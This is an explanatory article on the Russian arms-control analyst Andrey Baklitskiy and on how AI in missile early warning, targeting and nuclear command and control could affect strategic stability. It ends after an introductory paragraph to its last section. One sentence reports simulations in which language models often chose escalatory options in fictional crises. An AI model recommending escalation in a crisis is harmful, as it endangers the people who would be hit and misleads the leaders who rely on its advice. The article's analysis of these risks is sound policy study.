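# Andrey Baklitskiy on artificial intelligence, nuclear command and control, and strategic stability

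## Who is Andrey Baklitskiy, and how much has he written about AI?

Andrey Baklitskiy (also spelled Andrei Baklitsky; in Russian, Андрей Баклицкий) is a Russian analyst of nuclear arms control. He is a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, where he works on nuclear risk reduction, meaning measures such as hotlines and notifications that make nuclear use less likely without first requiring disarmament. He is not an AI specialist, and none of his main works is about AI. His work is indirectly relevant to the debate about AI because armed forces are weighing its use in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and help leaders respond, and he has long worked on how new weapons and mutual suspicion affect the risk of nuclear war.

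### Career

The fullest account of Baklitskiy's early life is an interview by Selyavin (2025), *«Без галстука» № 75 с Андреем Баклицким*, from the series "Without a Tie". He comes from Chișinău, in what was then Soviet Moldova, and finished school in Yekaterinburg. He studied international relations at Ural State University, which later merged into Ural Federal University, and wrote his thesis on Spanish and British colonial rivalry in Latin America. He also trained as a simultaneous interpreter and worked for a while on the construction of a power station unit. One of his teachers, Dmitry Pobedash, got him interested in nuclear weapons. A Model UN conference in Tyumen then led him to the non-proliferation summer schools in Tomsk, and he got an internship at PIR Center on his second attempt.

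PIR Center is a Moscow think tank that works on nuclear non-proliferation and arms control. Baklitskiy says he began working in the field in 2011, when New START, the US–Russian treaty limiting deployed strategic nuclear forces, came into force. He remembers that period as optimistic and thinks the world has been getting worse since. At PIR Center he launched a website and edited bulletins, and from 2014 to 2017 he directed the programme "Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation". He spent much of his time on Iran, working on unofficial and semi-official expert talks about a possible agreement on its nuclear programme. He also attended the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and preparatory meetings for it in 2013 and 2014, according to European Leadership Network's *Andrey Baklitskiy*.

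In 2019–2020 he was a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He also held research posts at two institutions of the Russian Foreign Ministry, the Diplomatic Academy and later the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), which trains many of Russia's diplomats. He taught courses on nuclear non-proliferation and emerging technologies at both. In March 2022 PIR Center still listed him as a consultant and mentioned no post at UNIDIR, so he joined the institute after that. He was publishing there by 2024.

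UNIDIR is a research institute within the UN system. Its mandate includes assisting disarmament negotiations with "objective and factual studies" (UNIDIR 2023). Authors, not the institute, are responsible for the contents of its publications, so Baklitskiy's UNIDIR reports don't represent the position of the UN or of Russia. He told Selyavin that UNIDIR is funded mainly by voluntary contributions from states, and that anyone who works in the UN has, figuratively speaking, 193 bosses. In the same interview he warned young researchers that their professional judgement may at some point conflict with what officials say, and that deciding what to do then can be very hard.

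Baklitskiy also belongs to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and European arms-control specialists, and has sat on PIR Center's advisory board since 2024, according to PIR Center's *Baklitskiy, Andrey A*. That page, from December 2025, lists his expertise as non-proliferation, the Iranian nuclear programme and arms control.

### From a missile launch to a decision

One example explains most of the specialized terms in his subject. Suppose two nuclear powers, North and South, are in a crisis, and South fires missiles at North. Within a minute or so, North's satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. Ground radars detect the missiles later, once they rise above the horizon. Computers combine the signals, and officers judge whether the attack is real. The satellites, radars and data processing make up North's early warning.

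The officers then alert North's leader. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detection and checking have used up part of that, so the leader has minutes to decide. If the leader decides to retaliate, military communications carry the order to submarines, missile silos and bombers, where crews check that it is authentic and fire. Specialists use the term nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, for the people, procedures and systems through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send or withhold orders to nuclear forces.

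Whether North has to hurry depends on how much of its nuclear force would survive an attack. A counterforce strike, also called a disarming strike, is meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. Suppose North has 100 missiles and South can destroy 90 of them in such a strike, leaving ten. If South would not accept ten nuclear explosions for any gain, it has no reason to attack, and North can wait. North then has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. When both sides have this capability and neither has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, their relationship has strategic stability.

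Now suppose South acquires better sensors and more accurate weapons, so that it can destroy 99 of the 100 missiles. Its missile defences might stop the one that is left, so in a bad enough crisis South could start to consider a first strike. North can work this out too. Its obvious response is launch on warning, which means launching its nuclear weapons when it detects an attack, before the attack lands.

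Launch on warning saves the arsenal from a first strike, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) opens with his story. In September 1983, Petrov was in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring the computers that sifted satellite data on the United States, when the system reported five incoming missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

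Arithmetic also supported his scepticism. If a warning system produces one false alarm per decade and never misses a real attack, and the chance of a real attack in any decade is one in a hundred, then the expected number of alarms per decade is 1 false and 0.01 true. The probability that a given alarm is true is therefore 0.01/1.01, or about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but under most reasonable alternatives, even a good detector's alarms are usually false when the event is very rare. In a crisis, the prior chance of attack is higher, so the same alarm deserves more belief, but this is also when a mistake is most likely to be fatal. Inadvertent escalation is a slide towards nuclear use that no side planned, driven by misperception or miscalculation.

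### Where AI could enter the chain

Armed forces are rapidly bringing AI into all aspects of their operations, potentially including NC3, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) lists the parts of a nuclear deterrent that advanced AI could affect: missile early warning, intelligence and surveillance, NC3, and related conventional systems. It adds that technological and logistical factors may limit or slow adoption.

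AI could sort signals from the sensors faster than analysts can, and might get better at telling a missile from a space launch or a reflection. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, is optimistic that AI in early warning could help to prevent escalation, but only if governments understand the risks better. The arithmetic gives this some support. In the example, cutting false alarms from one a decade to one a century raises the probability that an alarm is true from 1 per cent to about 9, which still leaves ten false alarms for every true one. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so a model would have to learn what one looks like from tests, space launches and simulations, and its error rate in a real attack would remain a guess.

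Further along, AI could summarise the situation for the leader or recommend a response. SIPRI (2025) warns that a recommendation whose reasons nobody can inspect may bias a decision-maker towards acting. It also warns about AI outside nuclear systems. If AI speeds up a conventional war, leaders have less time to work out whether, say, a strike on a radar station is the prelude to something worse.

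AI could also help choose targets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), part of a research project on AI in NC3, covers targeting alongside warning and decision support. Adaptive targeting means revising the choice of targets as events unfold.

So far in the example, AI has helped the defender, North. It could equally help South find North's missiles, and this may be the more serious effect. The World Economic Forum article raises the possibility that AI, combined with drones, satellites and other sensors, would let countries locate and threaten each other's nuclear forces. SIPRI likewise warns that autonomy in systems with counterforce potential may threaten second-strike capabilities. In the example, this would raise the number of missiles destroyed from 90 towards 99. It could happen without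 AI in either country's NC3, so a promise to keep computers out of launch decisions would not prevent it.

Governments have come closest to a common position on the launch order itself. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes this as evidence of a growing international consensus. The principle is known as "human in the loop", meaning that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. What it requires in practice is unsettled, and a leader with four minutes to decide and a machine's recommendation on the screen would still formally be in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, since states have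 no agreed definitions and no mechanism of accountability. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds a lack of shared understanding of "human-on-the-loop", "human control" and "meaningful human control".

### What he has written, by date

None of Baklitskiy's known works sets out to analyse AI's role in that chain. Three of his early publications deal with the diplomacy of the 2010s, and none of them is about AI. The European Leadership Network credits him with editing a white paper for PIR Center on ten steps towards ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, as well as a report on Iran's place in its region and the world. He also co-wrote a paper for the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, on what the Iranian nuclear deal offered to Russian–US cooperation.

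Around 2019 and 2020 he turned to relations between the nuclear powers. In papers for PIR Center he examined new weapons technologies and their effect on the incentive to strike first. This subject is related to AI, but AI was not the topic of the papers.

Several other pieces are about arms control itself. Defense One's page *Andrey Baklitskiy* carries an article he wrote while at MGIMO with the American Alexandra Bell and the Chinese analyst Tong Zhao. *To Reboot Arms Control, Start with Small Steps* recommends an end to accusations, setting aside questions of structure and starting to talk. Baklitskiy and Zhao also contributed, with the American expert Lewis Dunn, to a UNIDIR paper, APLN's *Perspectives on the Logic of Strategic Arms Control*, on who advocates arms control and why, and how it relates to deterrence and disarmament. Baklitskiy also spoke at a University of Oslo online seminar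 on the agenda for US–Russian strategic relations over the following five years. All of these are about diplomacy between governments, with AI at most in the background.

His main publication at UNIDIR is Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024), *Nuclear Risks*, which went online in January 2025. It summarises a retreat of senior non-governmental experts, some of them former officials, from the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The report covers deterrence, misperception, signalling and possible flashpoints, and mentions AI only briefly. Because it records what the participants said, those mentions do not necessarily give Baklitskiy's own opinion. The report is the only title under his name in UNIDIR's *Nuclear weapons risk reduction*, a list of publications from late 2020 to April 2026.

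The interview with Selyavin followed in February 2025 and does not cover AI. Baklitskiy considers it an open question whether, and how, nuclear deterrence works. Because nobody can run the experiment, he says, people often choose the theory they like. He is curious about how states and their leaders decide what counts as a risk and where risks come from, and he thinks most of international security comes down to how particular people behave. He mentioned a coming report on the views of states without nuclear weapons, but UNIDIR's list contained no such title by April 2026. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a UNIDIR paper on unilateral initiatives, lists him in its acknowledgements among eight people who commented on drafts.

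His published work, then, reaches AI mainly through new weapons technology and nuclear risk in general.

Division of labour may partly explain this. UNIDIR's website lists artificial intelligence as a focus area separate from nuclear weapons, and the institute runs a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. Baklitskiy works in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme. The Russian institutions he came from also have their own specialists in AI. PIR Center hosts *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military Artificial Intelligence"), a presentation by Kozyulin (2025), a chief researcher at the Diplomatic Academy. The presentation begins with a table headed "technological predetermination", which pairs technologies with the strategies of their day, from railways and the telegraph with Germany's Schlieffen Plan to aircraft with strategic bombing.

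## When does a new technology make a nuclear first strike more likely?

Baklitskiy set out his thinking on new weapons in a short paper for a joint project of PIR Center and CSIS. PIR Center (2019) published the Russian version on 13 December 2019. The English version, *High-precision long-range conventional systems and their impact on strategic stability* (Baklitskiy, 2020), is from February 2020.

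Baklitskiy uses strategic stability in its classical sense, which concerns only the United States and Russia. He takes three ways of maintaining it from a 1990 Soviet–American statement: making nuclear forces more survivable, removing incentives to strike first, and keeping a suitable relationship between offensive weapons and defences. In effect, he asks whether a new weapon threatens the forces that would retaliate, and whether it gives either side a reason to strike first.

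Trinkunas and Lin's *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue on emerging technologies applies the idea to rivals in general, not only to these two countries. The wider scope matters for AI because some rivals have small arsenals, which are easier to destroy than Russia's.

### Precision missiles, gliders and interceptors in space

Baklitskiy starts with long-range conventional missiles such as the American Tomahawk. Some Russian experts think the United States could destroy Russia's nuclear forces with these, and the American researchers Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have also noted the possibility. Most Russian experts disagree. They argue that the warheads are too weak, the targets are too hard to find, there are too few missiles, and such an attack could not come as a surprise. Baklitskiy also concludes that the existing American arsenal isn't enough for a disarming strike.

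He still sees a danger that conventional missiles could be used alongside nuclear weapons in a first strike. He also thinks a purely conventional attack on Russia could turn nuclear, because it would probably hit sites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In his view, the end of the INF Treaty in 2019 made both dangers worse by letting the United States put intermediate-range missiles near Russia's borders. He favoured a moratorium on these missiles. Washington said the new missiles would be conventional, but some belong to families that have also carried nuclear warheads, so Russia might not know whether an incoming missile was nuclear.

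His second case is hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Intercontinental missile warheads have flown that fast for decades, but the new weapons combine that speed with the ability to manoeuvre. A rocket launches a boost-glide vehicle, which then separates and glides to its target on an unpredictable path and may evade ordinary early-warning radars.

Baklitskiy expected hypersonic gliders to have mixed effects on stability. Russia's glider, Avangard, carries a nuclear warhead and is designed to get past American missile defences. To the extent that it does, Russia can be surer of being able to retaliate, which helps stability. He expected the American gliders to have shorter range, higher precision and conventional warheads. In sufficient numbers and close enough to Russia, they could threaten its nuclear forces much as other precision missiles do, with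 added uncertainty about their payload and destination. Gliders could also affect stability indirectly, because the United States might put new sensors in orbit to defend against them, and these would also help it intercept ordinary ballistic missiles.

Baklitskiy thought hypersonic gliders might remain a niche weapon because they were expensive and suited to a narrow range of missions. New START also limited their numbers by capping the missiles that carry them, but the treaty expired in February 2026.

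Baklitskiy is less critical of Russian weapons than of American ones in this part of the paper. A nuclear glider that radars detect late could also be useful in a surprise attack on American command posts, and he doesn't consider how American officials might view that. Satellites would still detect the rocket launch, so the United States would lose only part of its warning.

The third case is space-based interceptors, which could hit a missile in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before it releases warheads and decoys. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment, and a working system needs a great many. Baklitskiy cites a 2011 estimate by the director of the US Missile Defense Agency that such a system would take 960 satellites, $282 billion and ten years. He judged boost-phase interception unfeasible in the medium term.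 The cost would at first push the United States towards a smaller constellation, not much better than the defences it already had. The satellites would also be vulnerable, which would speed up work on anti-satellite weapons.

He thought weak support among American experts and politicians might slow or end the idea. That forecast has not held, because President Trump made space interceptors part of his Golden Dome missile shield. The argument about cost has held up better. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses budgets for the US Congress, estimated that such a shield would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the 7,800 interceptors in orbit account for more than 60 per cent of that and could engage only ten targets at once. That is 780 interceptors for each missile. Hussein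 (2026) reports that the CBO priced one illustrative design because the administration has not said what the system will look like. The shield would probably fail to stop an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026). The official price is far lower, at $185 billion. Axios' *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit* (2026) quotes the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, telling Congress that he will not produce space interceptors for the boost phase unless they are affordable and scalable.

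Overall, Baklitskiy concluded that the new weapons would not significantly affect strategic stability in the short and medium term. He added that Russia would continue to judge American capabilities together, since missile defences have fewer missiles to intercept if other weapons have already destroyed most of Russia's missiles.

### Believing that a first strike would work

The paper's last finding is that even if no new technology gives an adversary the capability to threaten Russia's second strike, stability can fail if the adversary has "the illusion that it has such a capability". Baklitskiy's example is President Trump's 2017 statement that US missile defence was 97 per cent effective. Baklitskiy says it caused understandable concern about what a commander-in-chief might decide based on flawed estimates.

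Baklitskiy, Cameron and Pifer (2021), in *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship*, give the test record of the main American interceptor as 11 hits in 19 attempts, or 58 per cent. If four interceptors are fired at one warhead and their failures are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.42 to the fourth power, or about 3 per cent. Four interceptors would therefore have about a 97 per cent chance of stopping one warhead under test conditions. But the United States had 44 of these interceptors, enough to fire four at each of 11 warheads, and Russia could deploy more than 1,400 warheads on its missiles. Three decoys with each warhead would reduce the number the interceptors could cover from 11 to two. The failures would also not be independent if all the interceptors shared a design flaw.

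In the earlier example, South could destroy 90 of North's 100 missiles, leaving ten. Suppose South's defences have a 58 per cent chance of stopping each of those. About four would get through, and the chance of stopping all ten is below half a per cent. A leader who believes the defences have a 97 per cent chance of stopping each missile will put the chance of stopping all ten at 74 per cent. Although the weapons are the same, that belief makes a first strike look like a gamble that someone might take in a bad crisis.

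Baklitskiy offers no evidence that Trump believed the number or that it influenced any decision. A president has advisers who know the test record, and in its own 2019 review of missile defence the administration relied on deterrence, not interception, to deal with Russian and Chinese arsenals. Still, Moscow can't be sure what an American president believes. In May 2025 Trump put the success rate of Golden Dome, which had not yet been built, at "very close to a hundred percent", according to the transcript on govinfo, the US government's document site.

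A state can also overestimate an adversary's technology. Baklitskiy and colleagues argue that Russian planners tend to overestimate any missile defence. They write that strategic defences are destabilising even though they are ineffective against all but the most limited threats, because other nuclear powers build weapons to beat what the defences might become. Overestimates by either side can therefore do harm even when the weapon doesn't work. The 2020 paper proposes a modest remedy of high-quality analysis and public awareness campaigns.

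### Applying the test to AI

Baklitskiy mentions AI only once in these two papers, when the 2021 paper includes AI-controlled drone swarms among the weapons in attack scenarios that Russians discuss. Any conclusion about AI drawn from his test is therefore an inference from his work, not a claim he makes. Other analysts do group AI with the weapons he discusses. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, covers it together with hypersonic weapons and military activity in space.

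If AI helps an attacker find missiles, it weakens one of the four reasons why a conventional disarming strike is expected to fail. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how this might work. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers continuously. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines, and algorithms could combine the data almost in real time.

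Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, doubts that this would be enough. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. After half an hour, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. At sea, underwater drones are small, have little power and communicate poorly through water.

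Suppose the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, independently. The chance of destroying all 50 is only 8 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, it rises to 61 per cent. A difference of four percentage points can therefore make a hopeless attack tempting, and a leader would have no good way of knowing which figure was true. Baklitskiy's point about illusions seems most relevant to AI when leaders face this uncertainty.

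In its June 2025 paper on military AI outside nuclear systems, SIPRI expects large and diverse arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable. It names India, North Korea and Pakistan as states with smaller forces. By Baklitskiy's test, AI would then leave the US–Russian balance more or less intact and weaken stability elsewhere. The near term may be short, though, and Horowitz concedes that tracking would become a greater risk if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers on average expected an algorithm to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, but it took less than ten. Related technologies such as batteries and underwater communications may well advance more slowly.

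Ukraine's strikes on Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar are a partial test of Baklitskiy's worry about conventional attacks on dual-use sites. According to SIPRI, Ukraine used AI-enabled drones in these strikes. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such attacks don't automatically lead to nuclear use. But the strikes damaged only a small part of Russia's nuclear forces, and a campaign that seemed to threaten most of them could end differently.

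AI advice could produce the overconfidence more directly. A targeting system might report 97 per cent confidence that it had located every launcher, but that figure would be based on exercises and past data, while a real opponent would be hiding and using decoys. SIPRI observes that AI may predict well when physical laws govern the outcome, such as where a missile will land, and badly when it has to infer intentions. A leader considering a first strike needs to know both where the missiles are and whether the other side is about to fire.

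People also tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. SIPRI also cites simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. Those models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

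AI that speeds up warfare could give a state a reason to strike first, even though it destroys no missiles. Horowitz suggests that countries may fear losing a conventional war before they have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That could push them towards launch on warning, or towards authorising commanders in advance to launch. The danger depends on the state. SIPRI points out that Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, whereas China and India usually store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime and would need longer. AI could also give leaders more time to think by recognising a launch faster, but only if armed forces left them that time instead of planning for a faster response.

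### How the risk changes with experience

Horowitz mainly argues that these risks will change as people get used to AI. At first, users expect more of a technology than it can deliver, and automation bias is at its worst. A "trust gap" follows, often after accidents, when the technology is better than people think. Officers may then ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. In the last stage, expectations match performance. Horowitz allows that a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

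In his view, the most important factor is how confident a state is in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to risk using AI in its nuclear forces, but one that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be tempted to automate. This fits Baklitskiy's test and suggests a vicious circle in which one state's AI seems able to find another's launchers, so the second state loses confidence and may automate its own response.

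Horowitz calls his three-stage model notional and says the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim. Nuclear warning may not reach the last stage, because people learn to trust a calculator by checking its answers, and they can't check a warning system in the same way without records of real attacks. New AI models also replace old ones within months, and experience with one may not carry over to the next.

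### Where the comparison with missiles fails

Baklitskiy's principle that a technology matters if it makes retaliation less certain, or makes someone think so, also applies to AI. But unlike the three weapons he discusses, AI can advise the person making a decision, whereas a hypersonic missile can shorten the time they have to make it. Horowitz thinks AI is distinctive because it can both add speed and encourage leaders to hand their judgement to an algorithm.

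AI capabilities are also much harder to observe than missiles or satellites. Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors under New START, and anyone can estimate the cost of a satellite system from the number of satellites and their price. Horowitz notes that the level of autonomy in a weapon is not directly observable, and the same is true of a targeting model's accuracy. New missiles also take years to develop. Avangard grew out of a Soviet project of the 1980s and reached the Russian armed forces in 2019, which gave the United States plenty of time to study it. A state could take just one night to update the software it uses to track an opponent's launchers, and the opponent might have to guess whether the update worked.

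## What do Russian experts fear, and where does AI come in?

In his 2020 paper, Baklitskiy treated false beliefs about weapons as a danger in themselves. At UNIDIR, he wrote up a meeting where experts from the five recognised nuclear powers described their countries' fears. AI hardly came up, but other Russian authors have written about it directly, and the fears voiced at the meeting help explain why using AI in early warning is so sensitive.

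### The retreat in Montreux

The experts met in Montreux, Switzerland, from 31 August to 2 September 2023. Baklitskiy wrote the report with Sarah Ruth Opatowski, a research assistant at UNIDIR. They count 14 participants, while UNIDIR's event page gives 18. The participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it, so the report attributes views to "Russian experts" or "one participant" without naming anyone.

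The account of each country's view of nuclear risk draws only on that country's own experts, who were describing how they thought their governments saw things, not stating official policy. Baklitskiy doesn't say which of them he agrees with. There were 14 people from five countries, so "the Russian view" may be the view of two or three people.

The participants discussed four types of nuclear use, taken from an earlier UNIDIR study by Wilfred Wan:

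- Doctrinal use follows a state's declared policy, usually as retaliation.
- Escalatory use happens in a crisis or war, whether or not the state's doctrine provides for it.
- Unauthorised use is the work of rogue officials or non-state groups, perhaps with a stolen or crude device.
- Accidental use results from technical malfunction and human error.

These types overlap. If Petrov's superiors had believed the 1983 alarm and launched, the cause would have been an accident, but the launch could have followed doctrine.

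Inadvertent escalation is not listed separately, yet one participant said it had become the defining scenario in diplomacy on nuclear risk. The report gives four explanations for this, and only one concerns the danger itself: misunderstandings are becoming more likely as treaties and transparency arrangements disappear and relations get worse. The other three concern what is convenient for nuclear-armed governments. The subject suits the way they see the world, and little can happen without their consent. They can work on it without giving up deterrence or the ambiguity of their threats. They also have familiar tools for it, such as hotlines, which don't require them to settle deeper disputes. The attention it gets is therefore poor evidence that it is the most likely route to nuclear war. Participants also said that fear of intentional use had grown, for the first time in a long while.

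### What the Russian experts said

The Russian experts named a massive disarming strike as one of three main risks. They thought the START treaties had made a purely nuclear strike much less viable, though New START, the last of those treaties, has since expired. They saw a greater risk in an integrated strike, which uses nuclear and conventional weapons at the same time. Some "more radical" Russian analysts had warned that American cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could carry out a disarming strike alone, but the experts expected a war with NATO to involve both nuclear and conventional weapons. Baklitskiy took a similar position in 2020.

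The experts also feared that a limited nuclear exchange would grow into an all-out war that nobody could stop. They attributed this danger to modern strategies that include limited nuclear options, even a single strike meant as a signal. They said very few rules would be left after any first use, so nobody could predict what would follow.

Their remaining concern was the spread of nuclear materials, technology and devices, including to terrorists. They were more worried about the security of nuclear facilities because interest in nuclear energy was growing in regions with armed conflicts.

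The American experts worried less about large counterforce attacks than about an adversary using a few nuclear weapons to make the United States or its allies back down. The Chinese experts feared escalation and miscalculation between nuclear powers, and suspected that Washington might want the ability to carry out a disarming first strike. British and French participants talked more about the erosion of norms and the nuclear order.

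These fears can reinforce each other. If the United States acquires small nuclear weapons to deter a limited Russian strike, Russians may think it is preparing for a limited strike of its own.

In the chapter on Russian views, Baklitskiy and Opatowski add that fear of a disarming strike could lead to launch-on-warning postures, by the same logic as for North in the earlier example. They don't claim that Russia has adopted launch on warning. A state that considers its second-strike forces inferior or vulnerable may also build more weapons.

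Someone at the retreat objected that a successful disarming strike would need preparations too large to go unnoticed with current technology. If that is right, a leader could discount an alarm that comes without visible preparations, much as Petrov discounted a warning of five missiles. But the objection is weaker during a conventional war, when an integrated strike would probably come, because aircraft, ships and missile units would be moving anyway.

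### Two mentions of AI

Baklitskiy and Opatowski mention AI in two places. One is a passage on "convergence between nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities", where they write that conventional forces and new technologies such as cyber and AI could contribute to this convergence. Non-nuclear capabilities complicate risk reduction because they can support nuclear missions or threaten nuclear forces, and because some belong to states without nuclear weapons. For example, an ally without nuclear weapons might run the software that searches satellite images for an opponent's missile launchers, which would blur the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

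The other mention is in a suggestion for future cooperation. Neither passage describes how AI might contribute to a war, and the report does not list AI among the fears of experts from any of the five countries.

### What Russian authors hope to gain from AI

Russian experts are interested in AI, though it barely came up at the retreat. Two months later, the European Leadership Network published *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a bibliography of the Russian debate. Its compiler, Oleg Shakirov, has worked at PIR Center and the Diplomatic Academy, as Baklitskiy has, according to the network's page on him.

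Shakirov found that one group of authors writes in military journals about the technical side of managing nuclear forces, early warning and command, while another writes in international-relations journals about strategic stability and arms control. The two groups only occasionally overlap. This is a problem because the people who know what radar software can do seldom think about how Washington will interpret it. Baklitskiy belongs to the diplomatic side, which may be another reason he has written so little about AI.

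Some of the military projects are mundane. In an earlier article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich describes a 2015 model for automating supplies to mobile missile units. Its designers expected it to make communications more stable under electronic attack and to reduce how much information units had to transmit. He also describes a 2018 neural network for predicting how much longer missile components would last, which its developers tested on air conditioning equipment.

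Stefanovich sees more potential for AI in early warning. It could estimate the scale of an attack, its source, the likely damage and perhaps the attacker's intentions, and help commanders prepare a response. It could then help them move forces out of danger and keep the plan for retaliation up to date. In his 2025 article, Stefanovich expects AI to become deeply integrated into defence over the next decade, and he considers its use in analysing data from satellites, early-warning systems and other radars particularly important.

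In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a comparison of the P5 for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2023) also finds that Russian analysts particularly value AI for processing radar information. They consider the risks of a malfunction there comparatively small, though some worry about crisis stability even when AI use is limited. Others want to build AI into the whole command structure instead of giving it isolated tasks.

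Senior officers have similar ambitions. Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, the head of the General Staff Academy, wanted self-learning AI for everything "from intelligence and weapons management to strategic forecasting and decision-making", according to a 2021 NATO Defense College paper. The American think tank CNAS (2024) judges that Russia is likely to apply AI in the command and control of its nuclear forces. Outsiders can't easily tell how far Russia has got. Saltini notes that it discloses no details and that open Russian discussion of AI in command and control is very limited.

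Stefanovich even expects some uses of AI to strengthen strategic stability. In his earlier article, he argues that AI can help Russian missiles survive, hit their targets and get past missile defences. He writes that the Russian Foreign Ministry bases strategic stability on the ability to strike the enemy and assure retaliation, so better missiles should help. His argument closely resembles Baklitskiy's about Avangard and has the same weakness, since such missiles would also be better for a first strike. Stefanovich concedes that states always assess an adversary's new capabilities as a potential threat.

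### What they fear from it

One fear is that an opponent's AI could threaten Russian command systems. It appears in *Future of arms control* by Buzhinskiy and Stefanovich (2021), a pair of papers for seminars that PIR Center held with CSIS. Evgeny Buzhinskiy, a retired lieutenant general who chaired PIR Center's executive board, lists AI among the technologies that can undermine command, control and communications, along with precision weapons, strike drones and directed-energy weapons. He adds that advances in AI and sensors could threaten the survival of nuclear-armed submarines.

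Buzhinskiy thinks breakthroughs could make big, rapid leaps in escalation more likely, though he doesn't imagine an adversary suddenly deciding to destroy Russia's deterrent. He doesn't explain how AI would disrupt a command system, so his paper is better evidence of what worries a senior Russian figure than of what AI can do.

Stefanovich's half of the publication doesn't depend on AI, but it helps explain the mechanism. When fast, precise missiles seem to be heading for nuclear weapons or command posts, leaders are under serious pressure to react. He expects growing pressure to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if ships and launchers that could fire such missiles are routinely close to a country's borders. Shakirov reports a related concern in the Russian literature, that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or command infrastructure. Ukraine's strikes on Russian bomber bases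 have since made this threat less hypothetical.

Attacks on command systems matter for launch on warning because a leader may fear losing both the missiles and the ability to order their launch. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Winter-Levy and Lalvani (2025) argue that states may want fewer steps between a warning and a counter-launch if they believe their command systems are vulnerable to AI-based attacks. Removing steps also leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake.

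Russian authors also have doubts about Russia's own AI. In his earlier article, Stefanovich worries that officers may come to base their assessments solely on a machine's conclusions. People would still take part in every decision, but an enemy who tampered with the incoming data could mislead both the software and the officers.

Shakirov quotes a Russian account of a detected missile launch. Radars and command posts established that a launch had taken place, but personnel made the final judgement after a comprehensive analysis of the missile's flight. If AI also did that analysis, the officers might no longer be making their own judgement, only checking one program's output against another's.

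Stefanovich also discusses Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet-built system for passing on launch orders if an attack has destroyed the normal chain of command. He writes that a human always remains part of the process, in line with the general Russian view that people should decide on nuclear use. But he considers a fully automatic retaliatory strike technologically feasible, and thinks giving machines the authority to launch could return to the agenda if strategic stability deteriorated quickly.

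Shakirov considers many debates about AI and nuclear weapons "infected with fears" of worst-case scenarios. Most of the literature that he and Saltini survey predates today's AI models. It discusses systems with narrow tasks, such as sorting radar signals, so it is weak evidence of what Russian planners now think about more general ones.

### Why a state that may launch on warning has most at stake

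The Russian experts in Montreux did not connect their fear of a disarming strike with AI in early warning. That connection is an inference, and it depends on the consequences of a mistake.

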